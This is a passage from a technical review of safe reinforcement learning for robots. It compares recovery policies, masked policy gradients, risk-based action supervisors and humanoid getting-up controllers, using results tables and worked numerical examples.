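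The auxiliary reward cut the cost by 28–46% and the reward by about 5%, so the task policies had themselves learned some caution. The benefit was smaller during training, when the ratio of average reward to average cost rose by only 4%, from 2.56 to about 2.67. A second ratio, based on the maximum reward and maximum cost, rose from 1.23 to 1.42 with one choice of $f$ but fell to 1.05 with the other. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the robot got stuck, so these results don't show that the auxiliary reward solved the problem they designed it for.

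The reward could also backfire, because it isn't potential-based and a robot can collect it by staying in danger and proposing the right action there. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a cart that spent half its time in the risky zone, proposing full braking while the recovery policy did the same, would get a discounted return of about 0.5 from this reward, compared with 0.0066 for driving to the goal from near the edge. The lower safety costs in the navigation tests suggest that the robot did not learn to exploit the reward this way there, where it could reach its targets quickly.

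Wang and colleagues also compared three measures of risk. The best was a critic that estimated the risk of acting at random. It led to more reward and less cost than the distance to the nearest obstacle, which in turn did better than a critic for a trained recovery policy. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' argument for measuring risk under the recovery policy. A possible explanation is that a good recovery policy can escape from most states, so its risk stays flat and then rises suddenly, while the risk of acting at random rises gradually on the way to an obstacle. The random policy's estimated risk did fall off evenly in all directions around an obstacle, unlike the recovery policy's.

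### Counting only the policy's own steps

Interventions cause a different problem for PPO and other on-policy algorithms, which learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced. When a recovery policy takes over for part of an episode, the data come from two policies. If the algorithm treats every action as the main policy's, its estimate of the policy gradient is biased.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by leaving the recovery policy's steps out of the gradient. In their method, the main policy acts inside a designated safe region $\mathcal R$ and a fixed recovery policy acts outside it. The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each action and one for each change of state. The main policy's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the factors for its own actions, so all the others drop out when one differentiates the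 logarithm of the product. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\left[G\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return of the two policies together, $G$ is the return of the whole episode, and $m_t$ is 1 if the robot is inside the safe region at step $t$ and 0 if it is outside. If the recovery policy takes 20 of the cart's 500 steps, only the other 480 count in the sum. What happens during the recovery still affects $G$. When a recovery fails, the low return therefore makes the main policy less likely to repeat the actions that took it out of the safe region.

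The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the main policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the recovery policy's. This fails if the recovery policy is deterministic, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Even with random recovery actions, the two policies behave so differently that the weights become extreme. A version that capped the weights at 10 lost 40% of the reward on one of the simulated robots.

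Daneshmand and colleagues also blame relabelling for the bias when on-policy algorithms use it, but this depends on what the algorithm records. If it stores the proposed action together with the probability of that action, the recovery steps contribute nothing on average. The proposal had no effect on what followed, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]=0$$

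because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Consistent relabelling therefore adds noise to the exact gradient but no bias. A bias can arise when the algorithm credits the main policy with an action that the recovery policy chose. One of the variants that Daneshmand and colleagues tested stores the recovery action with the probability of the proposed one, which is a mismatch of this kind.

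The masked gradient improves the robot's performance with its recovery policy in place, and Daneshmand and colleagues intend that policy to be permanent. Let $\beta$ be the share of time, with earlier steps weighted more, that the main policy would spend outside the safe region if run alone. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the returns with and without the recovery policy differ by at most $2r_{\max}\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is useful only if $\beta$ is below 1%.

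### Learning from successful recoveries

The masked gradient has no terms for states outside the safe region, so it can teach the main policy to stay inside but not how to get back. SafeExplorer adds an imitation loss for this purpose:

$$L=-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal R}w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a^{\text{rec}}_t\mid s_t),$$

where $N$ is the number of recovery steps and $\lambda=0.001$. The weight $w_t$ is 1 if the recovery brought the robot back into the safe region and 0 if the robot fell. This outcome gate stops the main policy from copying failed recoveries. Imitation also works where the task critic is flat, because it doesn't depend on reward.

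The method also corrects the critic's targets. The robot earns no reward while it recovers, so the value at the start of a $k$-step recovery is $\gamma^k$ times the value at its end. This is exact when the recovery policy and the environment are deterministic. On one robot, Ant, recoveries took 159 steps on average, which makes $\gamma^k$ about 0.2. Leaving the safe region therefore greatly lowers the main policy's value, even if the robot never falls.

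Daneshmand and colleagues tested three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The safe region covered states close to upright and grew steadily during training. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training, from ten runs per method. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian train a single policy under a limit on falls and have no recovery policy.

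| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

During training, PPO fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer on the three robots. SafeExplorer also earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on every robot. On Ant, for example, it earned 2,698, compared with 1,153 for CPO and 1,530 for PPO-Lagrangian. But CPO, which has no recovery policy, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, so SafeExplorer's advantage over CPO on those two robots is in reward. SafeExplorer had clearly fewer falls than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian only on Go1.

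The masked gradient alone did not produce these results. With an ordinary learned critic and no imitation, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. The variant with mismatched probabilities earned at least as much reward as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1, but fell 11 and 3.4 times as often, respectively.

Imitation mattered most on Ant, where the recovery policy is weak because its training penalised strong movements. SafeExplorer reached a fixed level of reward on Ant in all ten runs, and no variant without the outcome gate did so in more than two. To see why, Daneshmand and colleagues replayed the recovery policy from every state in which the robot had left the safe region during a training run. The robot survived 91.3% of 16,366 interventions with the gate, compared with 70.4% of 35,150 without the gate or its imitation loss. That is about 1,400 failed recoveries with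 the gate and 10,400 without it.

The main policy had learned to leave the safe region less often, and to leave it in states from which the recovery policy could usually bring it back. The recovery policy itself was the same in both cases. Each variant was trained only once, so another pair of runs might give a different gap. On HalfCheetah and Go1, where the recovery policy is reliable, survival rates were practically the same with and without the gate.

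On Ant, the main policy also learned to work without the recovery policy. With it switched off after training, SafeExplorer earned an average reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times in the evaluation, while the next best variant earned 1,215 and fell 460 times. On Go1, SafeExplorer still earned less without its recovery policy than with it.

All three robots receive a reward at every step for moving as required, so these experiments test safe exploration under dense rewards. In a sparse task, the masked gradient would still be close to zero until the robot found the goal. But the imitation loss would take effect from the first successful recovery, and might teach a robot to recover before it could do anything else.

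### The cost of a recovery policy

The fall counts assume that a working recovery policy is already available. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs in simulation from randomly chosen positions, many of them close to falling, with rewards for staying upright and near a normal pose. This gives the recovery policy the practice that safe training would prevent, but at the price of many more falls:

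| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction compared with PPO, task training only | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction including these falls | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |

On Ant, the total is 18,589 falls, about 22 times as many as for CPO. The comparison is more favourable if the early falls happen in simulation or on a protective rig, or if many tasks share one recovery policy. With the early falls spread over 40 training runs, the reductions compared with PPO are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

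A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On a two-legged walker, recovery policies below a certain quality led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a recovery policy on states from which the robot would otherwise fall. The share of these falls it prevented predicted later performance better than its training reward did.

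Training on a fixed set of recorded data causes no new falls. However, any failures in the data had to happen to a robot first, and the controller can learn little about states the data don't cover. Some researchers argue that a recovery policy is the better choice when no adequate dataset exists or when collecting one would cost more than training a recovery policy.

### Blocking no more than necessary

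A supervisor that blocks too much may keep the controller from ever finding the reward. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object that the risk estimates in Thananjeyan and colleagues' method depend partly on the task policy. Zhang and colleagues make much the same objection.

In RECREG, a supervisor estimates the probability of failure if a backup policy took over immediately after an action and stayed in control. The backup policy learns only to avoid failure, without discounting, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one. At step $t$, the supervisor allows the action if this probability is below a small allowance $\epsilon_t$. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of ever failing stays within a chosen limit $\epsilon$ if the allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$, the backup policy is safe enough at the start, and the supervisor's estimates are correct.

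They also replace relabelling. Whenever the supervisor rejects an action, the task critic learns a score of 0 for it. The theory assumes rewards are never negative, so no safe action can score lower. But with a reward of −1 per step, the rejected actions would score highest.

A sparse reward weakens this signal. When the cart can still stop near the edge, the best safe action scores only 0.0066, barely more than a rejected one. Before the cart first reaches the goal, every action scores 0. A table of values can record such a small difference exactly, but a neural network's errors could easily exceed it.

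Goodall and Belardinelli's tests include two small environments with sparse rewards. In the first, an agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid without touching lava, but it doesn't always move as intended. The second is a simplified Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, in which the agent has to collect one piece of food and avoid a ghost. The required probability of staying safe is 95% in the first and 99% in the second.

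| Method | Lava: reached goal | Lava: stayed safe | Pac-Man: got food | Pac-Man: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 30% | 37% | 99% | 40% |
| Fixed penalty for failure | 99.8% | 99.8% | 93% | 88% |
| CPO | 0% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| RECREG, learned risk | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91% | 89% |
| RECREG, learned model | 99.7% | 99.8% | 6% | 98% |
| RECREG, exact model | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

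CPO shows the conflict clearly, because it learned to avoid the lava but never reached the goal. Two other methods that limit expected cost never reached it either. RECREG solved the lava task in all its versions, but so did a plain penalty of 10 for failure, which may be enough for a task this simple.

In Pac-Man, only the version that had the exact rules of the game met the safety requirement. The version that estimated the rules from experience was nearly as safe, but its agent hardly ever got the food. The version that learned the risk directly got the food but was caught too often. RECREG's basic idea evidently works when the supervisor's estimates are accurate, but poor estimates can make the agent either unsafe or far too cautious.

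Goodall and Belardinelli's accuracy guarantee for the learned model requires the agent to visit every combination of state and action a minimum number of times. With their settings for the lava grid, the minimum is about $4\times10^{11}$ visits per combination, ignoring a constant factor, and it applies even to squares next to the lava. The agent needed far less experience in practice, but the guarantee still depends on data from states that a safe agent avoids.

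The comparison with the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues is not entirely fair. In most tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli set that method's risk threshold by dividing the total allowance equally among the steps, which gives 0.000125 for the 400 steps of the lava task. They say this approach is typically overly conservative, and describe a less strict one for RECREG that carries unused allowance forward.

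For larger problems, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains policies inside that model. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.0018 to 0.00025 with no loss of score. In a navigation task, it reduced violations from 5.6% to 0.5%, but the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3.

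### Shaping the backup policy

The backup policy also learns from a sparse signal, a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Goodall and Belardinelli tried two kinds of potential-based shaping to help it learn on a 15-by-15 grid, with a rule about what the agent must do after entering certain squares. A 22-state automaton tracks whether the agent has an obligation to fulfil and how close it is to breaking the rule. Each kind of shaping assigns a number $v(q)$ to every automaton state $q$ and adds $\gamma v(q')-v(q)$ to the cost of moving from $q$ to $q'$.

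In the first kind, $v$ is calculated automatically and increases as the automaton approaches a violation. This slightly destabilised learning, and the agent settled on a worse policy. In the second, $v$ is the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state, where the agent has no outstanding obligations. This made learning more stable and led to the best policy.

The difference was greater for the method with a fixed penalty. The first kind of shaping made the agent so cautious that it earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward.

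The helpful potential measures distance from normal, and the harmful one measures closeness to failure. For recovery, the helpful one seems more useful because the agent can use it to learn which way to go. Two automaton states can be equally close to a violation even when one is one step from normal and the other is ten. However, shaping with the harmful potential also assigns an infinite value to violations, which goes beyond ordinary potential-based shaping and may explain part of its success. Goodall and Belardinelli ran this comparison on only one task.

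### Restarting where the policy does badly

If failures are harmless, as in a simulator, engineers can give a controller the practice it lacks by starting episodes in difficult states. Starting near the reward helps the policy gradient, as in the chain example of Agarwal and colleagues, and starting near danger lets the controller practice recovery. Engineers must then choose which states to use.

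*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, a method that builds an archive of states the agent has visited, favouring those that are unfamiliar or whose values the network predicts badly. At intervals, RARE pauses training and runs the current policy many times from each archived state to measure how well it performs. By a standard bound, estimating a success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs per state, so this testing can require a lot of computation.

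RARE then estimates the regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible performance from that state:

$$\hat R(s)=E_{\text{best}}(s)-E(s).$$

$E(s)$ is the policy's measured performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible performance is unknown, so $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best recorded in earlier tests from nearby states, or 1 if there were no such tests. One version of the method starts more episodes from states with high regret. Another trains the network more often on experience from episodes that started in those states. As the agent gets better at the task from its original starting states, the emphasis shifts towards the archive.

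Gros and colleagues illustrate this with a racing game in which a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall. The reward is 100 for finishing, −20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. On one map, a car trained with the standard algorithm DQN, always starting from the same line, finished with a probability of 0.50. The probability was 0.65 with Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from archived states but does not test the policy there, and 0.74 with RARE. Restarting from archived states and choosing those states well therefore both seem to have helped.

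The regret estimate doesn't reliably distinguish doomed states from states the policy hasn't yet mastered. Suppose that no archived state near $x=10$, $v=4$ has led to a success. If the cart fails RARE's first test there, the regret is 1 and the state gets plenty of practice. If the cart fails the next test too, the best recorded performance nearby is now 0, so the regret is 0 and the state gets very little further practice, although full braking would save the cart. The opposite error can occur close to the boundary. A cart at $x=7.9$, $v=4$ is doomed, but a success from $x=8.1$ would make its estimated regret high, and RARE would keep restarting episodes from that state.

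## Robots that get up after a fall

A humanoid robot that has fallen must get up using movements it never makes while walking, and until it learns them it almost never reaches a standing position. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge and needed human help in 25 of those 26. Controllers trained in simulation can now get some humanoids up within seconds, but none of them learned from a reward given only for standing.

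### Why height is a poor guide

The obvious dense reward is the height of the robot's head, but it can steer learning away from the movements needed to get up. A robot lying on its face may have to roll over or pull its legs in before its head rises. He et al. note that the torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can tilt up.

One term in their reward is proportional to $e^h-1$, where $h$ is the height of the head in metres. Suppose a robot is propped on its arms with its head at 0.5 metres, which gives 0.65 per step. Standing, with the head at 1.2 metres, would give 2.32, but the robot must first lower its head to 0.1 metres to tuck in its legs. With 50 steps per second and $\gamma=0.99$, staying propped up has a return of 65. Tucking for two seconds and then standing has a return of 92, but if tucking takes four seconds, the return is only 40. If tucking takes more than about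 2.8 seconds, the best policy under this reward is to stay on the arms. Even when standing up would give a higher return, a robot that tucks in its legs and then fails to stand gets less reward than if it had stayed on its arms.

A height reward can also be nearly flat at floor level. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the reward $\exp[-(h-1.261)^2/0.5^2]$, where $h$ is now the height of the torso. Its slope is 18 times smaller at 0.2 metres than at 0.9. They therefore also reward the robot for moving like recorded examples of getting up, and assist it early in training. In simulation, their robot got up in 96.8% of trials.

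### HumanUP: find a motion, then slow it down

HumanUP, a method from He and colleagues, uses separate policies for rolling over and getting up. The first rolls the robot from its front onto its back, with a reward that depends only on its orientation. The second gets it up from its back. The second policy's reward combines height with terms for standing on both feet, pressing harder on them, holding the body upright and moving symmetrically. One term gives a fixed reward whenever the robot is higher than it was a step earlier, with no penalty for sinking, so a robot could collect it by bobbing up and down. However, the head-height term alone gives over ten times as much for standing, which leaves little reason to bob.

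Each policy is trained in two stages. The first stage searches for any motion that gets the robot up, using a simplified body shape, one lying pose mixed with some standing ones, and only weak penalties for violent movement. The resulting motion takes less than a second, which would be unsafe on a real robot, so He and colleagues stretch it to eight seconds. They then train a second policy to follow the slower motion from thousands of different poses and on varied ground, with the full body shape and strong penalties. A four-second version needed too much force, and training on a version ten times slower than the original did not converge.

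The table shows success rates in simulation, on poses that were not used in training.

| Version | Getting up from the back | Rolling onto the back | Getting up from the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| One starting pose | 65.4% | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| First stage only | 24.8% | 43.5% | 27.6% |
| Simplified body shape in both stages | 94.0% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Strictly symmetric movements | 84.6% | 75.5% | 67.1% |

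A single-stage version, with all the rewards, penalties and variations present from the start, never learned to get up. He et al. attribute this to the strict penalties. Discounting may also have contributed, because slow movements delay the reward for standing. With $\gamma=0.99$, that reward keeps 61% of its value if the robot takes one second to stand, but only 1.8% if it takes eight. The second stage avoids this delay by rewarding the robot at every step for staying close to the known motion.

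Controllers that did well in simulation were not always usable. An earlier method by Tao and colleagues got up from the front in 99.0% of simulated trials, but its actions were 30 times as jerky as HumanUP's. The version trained with the simplified body shape failed all five attempts with a real robot on flat ground, probably because the robot's contacts with the floor differed from those in the simulation.

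HumanUP raised a real Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, from its back to standing in 78.3% of attempts across six surfaces, including muddy grass and snow. The manufacturer's controller succeeded in 41.7%. HumanUP also rolled the robot over in 98.3% of attempts, which the manufacturer's controller cannot do, and it got the robot standing in about six seconds instead of eleven.

### Starting on the floor

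A robot that walks well rarely falls, so it seldom practises getting up. Starting episodes in the unsafe state, with the robot on the floor, addresses this coverage problem directly. If the robot normally falls in one episode out of 1,000, starting half of all episodes on the floor gives it about 500 times as many chances to practise.

More practice does not help much if every attempt fails. Suppose getting up has three phases and an untrained robot completes each with probability 1/100. From the floor it succeeds once in a million attempts, but from the start of the last phase it succeeds once in 100. After mastering that phase, it can practise the one before. Starting partway through helps here for the same reason as in the chain of Agarwal and colleagues.

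Chen, Wang and colleagues (*HiFAR*, 2025) start episodes from six key poses, three from a motion for getting up from the front and three from a motion for getting up from the back. The reward for standing rose in four steps during training, which they interpret as the robot learning to stand from one key pose after another. This fits the argument, but they did not train a version without the key poses for comparison.

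In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) start more episodes from low poses as training proceeds. At first, 20% of episodes start from low poses, 40% from intermediate ones and 40% from nearly standing ones. In the next stage, 40% start from low poses and 20% from nearly standing ones.

HumanUP's results are the best evidence that varied starting poses matter, since training from a single lying pose cut success by about two thirds when the robot started on its front. But every version of HumanUP learned from lying poses, so the results do not show how much starting on the floor helps compared with starting upright and waiting for falls.

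The starting poses can also omit important cases. A falling robot has momentum that a robot at rest on the floor lacks, so *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) treats recovering during a fall and getting up from rest as separate tasks, and starts episodes of the first near the onset of the fall. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that they tested their recovery policies without face-down starting poses, although a robot can end up face down while learning its task.

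Simulated falls are quick to generate. For HumanUP, He and colleagues generated 40,000 lying poses by dropping the robot from half a metre and simulating each fall for ten seconds. With 4,096 robots in parallel, the number they used for training, that would take less than two minutes of simulated time. *Learning to Recover* (2025) starts every episode by dropping a robot with wheeled legs from 1.1 metres with its motors off. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) mix random fallen states with ordinary starting poses while training a robot to perform martial arts. The resulting policy gets a real robot up in about 0.7 seconds, although it was trained without demonstrations of getting up.

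The same practice would be destructive on a real G1, because a fall can bend its joints, crack its housing and put it out of use for some time. HumanUP also needed about five billion steps of training, which would take one robot about three years without a break at 50 steps per second. Simulation also lets engineers place a robot directly in any pose, including halfway through a fall.

### Key poses from people

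Human demonstrations can supply the intermediate goals that a height reward lacks. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) filmed five falls and recoveries, adapted them to the G1's body and kept only widely spaced key poses. Their method, FIRM, gives the robot a dense reward for approaching the next pose and lets it learn the movements in between. Each episode starts at a random moment in a demonstration, with the motors off for up to a second, so the robot also learns to fall. Penalties discourage hard impacts.

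Xu and colleagues then train a single network on the resulting motions. During operation, a second network uses the robot's recent movements to select the next key pose from a stored collection, so the robot does not have to follow any one demonstration from beginning to end.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 84.2% of trials when it followed closely spaced poses and in 89.2% when it followed widely spaced ones. Adding the penalties for hard impacts raised the success rate to 93.2%, and the full method reached 94.1%. The peak force inside the joints fell only from 42.4 to 41.2 newtons, with a standard deviation of about 18.

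It isn't clear what the overall success rates are averages of. Xu and colleagues list four kinds of terrain for this test. Elsewhere they report that FIRM succeeds in 96.3% of trials on flat ground, 93.2% on uneven ground and 55.9% on wavy ground. Even if FIRM succeeded in every trial on the fourth terrain, its average across all four would be only 86.3%.

### Balance in the reward and the critic

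Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, use quantities that engineers have long used to judge whether a robot can keep its balance. The most important is the capture point, the place where a robot has to step in order to stop itself from falling:

$$\xi = p + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}}.$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the horizontal position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, $h$ is its height and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 15 centimetres ahead of it. A robot whose feet reach only 10 centimetres ahead has to take a step.

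The reward includes $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the capture point to the edge of the area covered by the feet and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls off. Poddar and colleagues define $d$ as negative inside that area. Because $d$ is squared, the formula as written gives the highest reward at the edge, when the robot is about to need a step, so their code presumably treats $d$ as zero inside. The critic also receives the capture point, the motion of the centre of mass and the robot's momentum, while the policy receives only sensor readings available on a real robot.

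The robot recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials. A version without the balance quantities never got up, which Poddar and colleagues take as evidence that those quantities were necessary. But that version also lacked the training curriculum, which at first allows ten times the real motor torque and then gradually removes the excess. HumanUP failed when trained in a single stage, which suggests that the lack of a curriculum could have been enough to prevent learning. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated these causes.

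The rule that ended an episode if the robot's centre of mass had not risen for two seconds may also have contributed, since it left little time to roll over or tuck in the legs. The listed starting poses include lying on the back but not on the front, where the time limit would probably matter more.

Lu and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a dense reward better. Their robot lies under a plate that it can lift but not push aside, so it has to crawl out before it can stand. It earns a reward whenever the total distance by which its body parts overlap the plate, seen from above, reaches a new minimum. Rewarding only new minimums stops it from collecting the reward by moving back and forth. With this and two related rewards for making room, the robot got up in 88.5% of trials. Without the three rewards, it got up in only 18.9%, although it still received a reward for escaping completely.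 Under plates that it could push aside, removing the three rewards lowered the success rate only from 98.6% to 83.0%, probably because trying to stand often moved the plate out of the way.

### Help that fades and limits that tighten

*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents HoST, a method that pulls the simulated robot upwards once its trunk is nearly vertical. The pull weakens as the robot gets better at staying up. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand only from a raised platform, where it did not have to get from lying to kneeling. HoST also trains separate critics for four groups of rewards, such as those for the task and those for smooth movement, and it never succeeded with a single critic for all of them.

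HiFAR first trains the robot on an easier version of the task. In this stage, the robot uses only the joints that move it forwards, backwards, up and down, with generous limits on torque. In the second stage, it can also move its hips sideways, but it has to cope with harder falls, such as those that leave its legs crossed, and must respect realistic limits. Chen and colleagues enlarge the network for this stage by adding layers whose weights start at zero, which preserves what the network has already learned. They did not compare two-stage training with training in one stage.

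Excess torque and upward pulls can let a simulated robot recover from states that the real machine could not recover from. This gives the robot successes to learn from, but the motion it learns may stop working when the help is removed. Reducing the help gradually gives the policy time to adapt.

The evidence for adding smoothness penalties late is weaker than the evidence for adding them at all. HumanUP's single-stage version changed the penalties, the body shape and the starting poses together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Lu and colleagues also introduced most of their penalties in a second stage, but did not test adding them earlier. HoST still achieved high success rates with a tight limit on actions from the beginning, though the movements were less natural. However, such penalties can do harm, as the weak recovery policy for Daneshmand and colleagues' Ant robot illustrates.

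HoST used L2C2, Kobayashi's method, as its smoothness penalty. In simulation, the robot succeeded about as often without the penalty. A real G1 stood up in all 20 attempts with it and in 11 of 20 without it. All five attempts on a slope without the penalty failed because the robot shook.

### Results on real robots

| Controller | Tested by | Conditions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | Huang and colleagues | Ground, platform, wall and slope | 20/20 |
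| HoST | Xu and colleagues | Flat mat; slippery surface | 1/10; 0/10 |
| FIRM | Xu and colleagues | Flat mat; slippery surface | 10/10; 8/10 |
| G1 manufacturer's | Xu and colleagues | Flat mat; slippery surface | 10/10; 7/10 |
| HiFAR | Chen and colleagues | Lying on the front or back | 40/40 |
| Balance-based | Poddar and colleagues | Lying, sitting, kneeling, crouching | 10/10 |
| ROOF | Lu and colleagues | Flat ground; under obstacles | 20/20; 95/150 |

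HoST's results differ greatly between laboratories. The method is very unlikely to explain the gap on flat ground, since both Xu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found that it succeeded in about 99% of simulated trials there. Differences in the robot, its starting pose or the way Xu and colleagues set up the controller could explain it. The gap makes any comparison between methods tested in different places unreliable. FIRM's advantage over the manufacturer's controller was one extra success in 20 attempts, which could easily be chance.

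The perfect scores also come from fairly mild conditions. HiFAR got a Booster T1, a robot 1.18 metres tall, back on its feet in less than three seconds on average. In simulation, however, the robot never got up from its back when its torso was twice as heavy as usual, or from its front on a very slippery floor. In three of the ten successful trials of the balance-based controller, the robot's joints began to oscillate after it stood up, and the operators stepped in.

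Lu and colleagues tested their robot in the widest range of difficult situations. It escaped from under a table in 27 of 35 attempts, but from under a board and a ladder in only 7 of 29. In some failures, an arm went between the rungs and a rung hooked the forearm as the robot tried to rise. Training had included only single flat plates, so the robot had never practised freeing a trapped limb.
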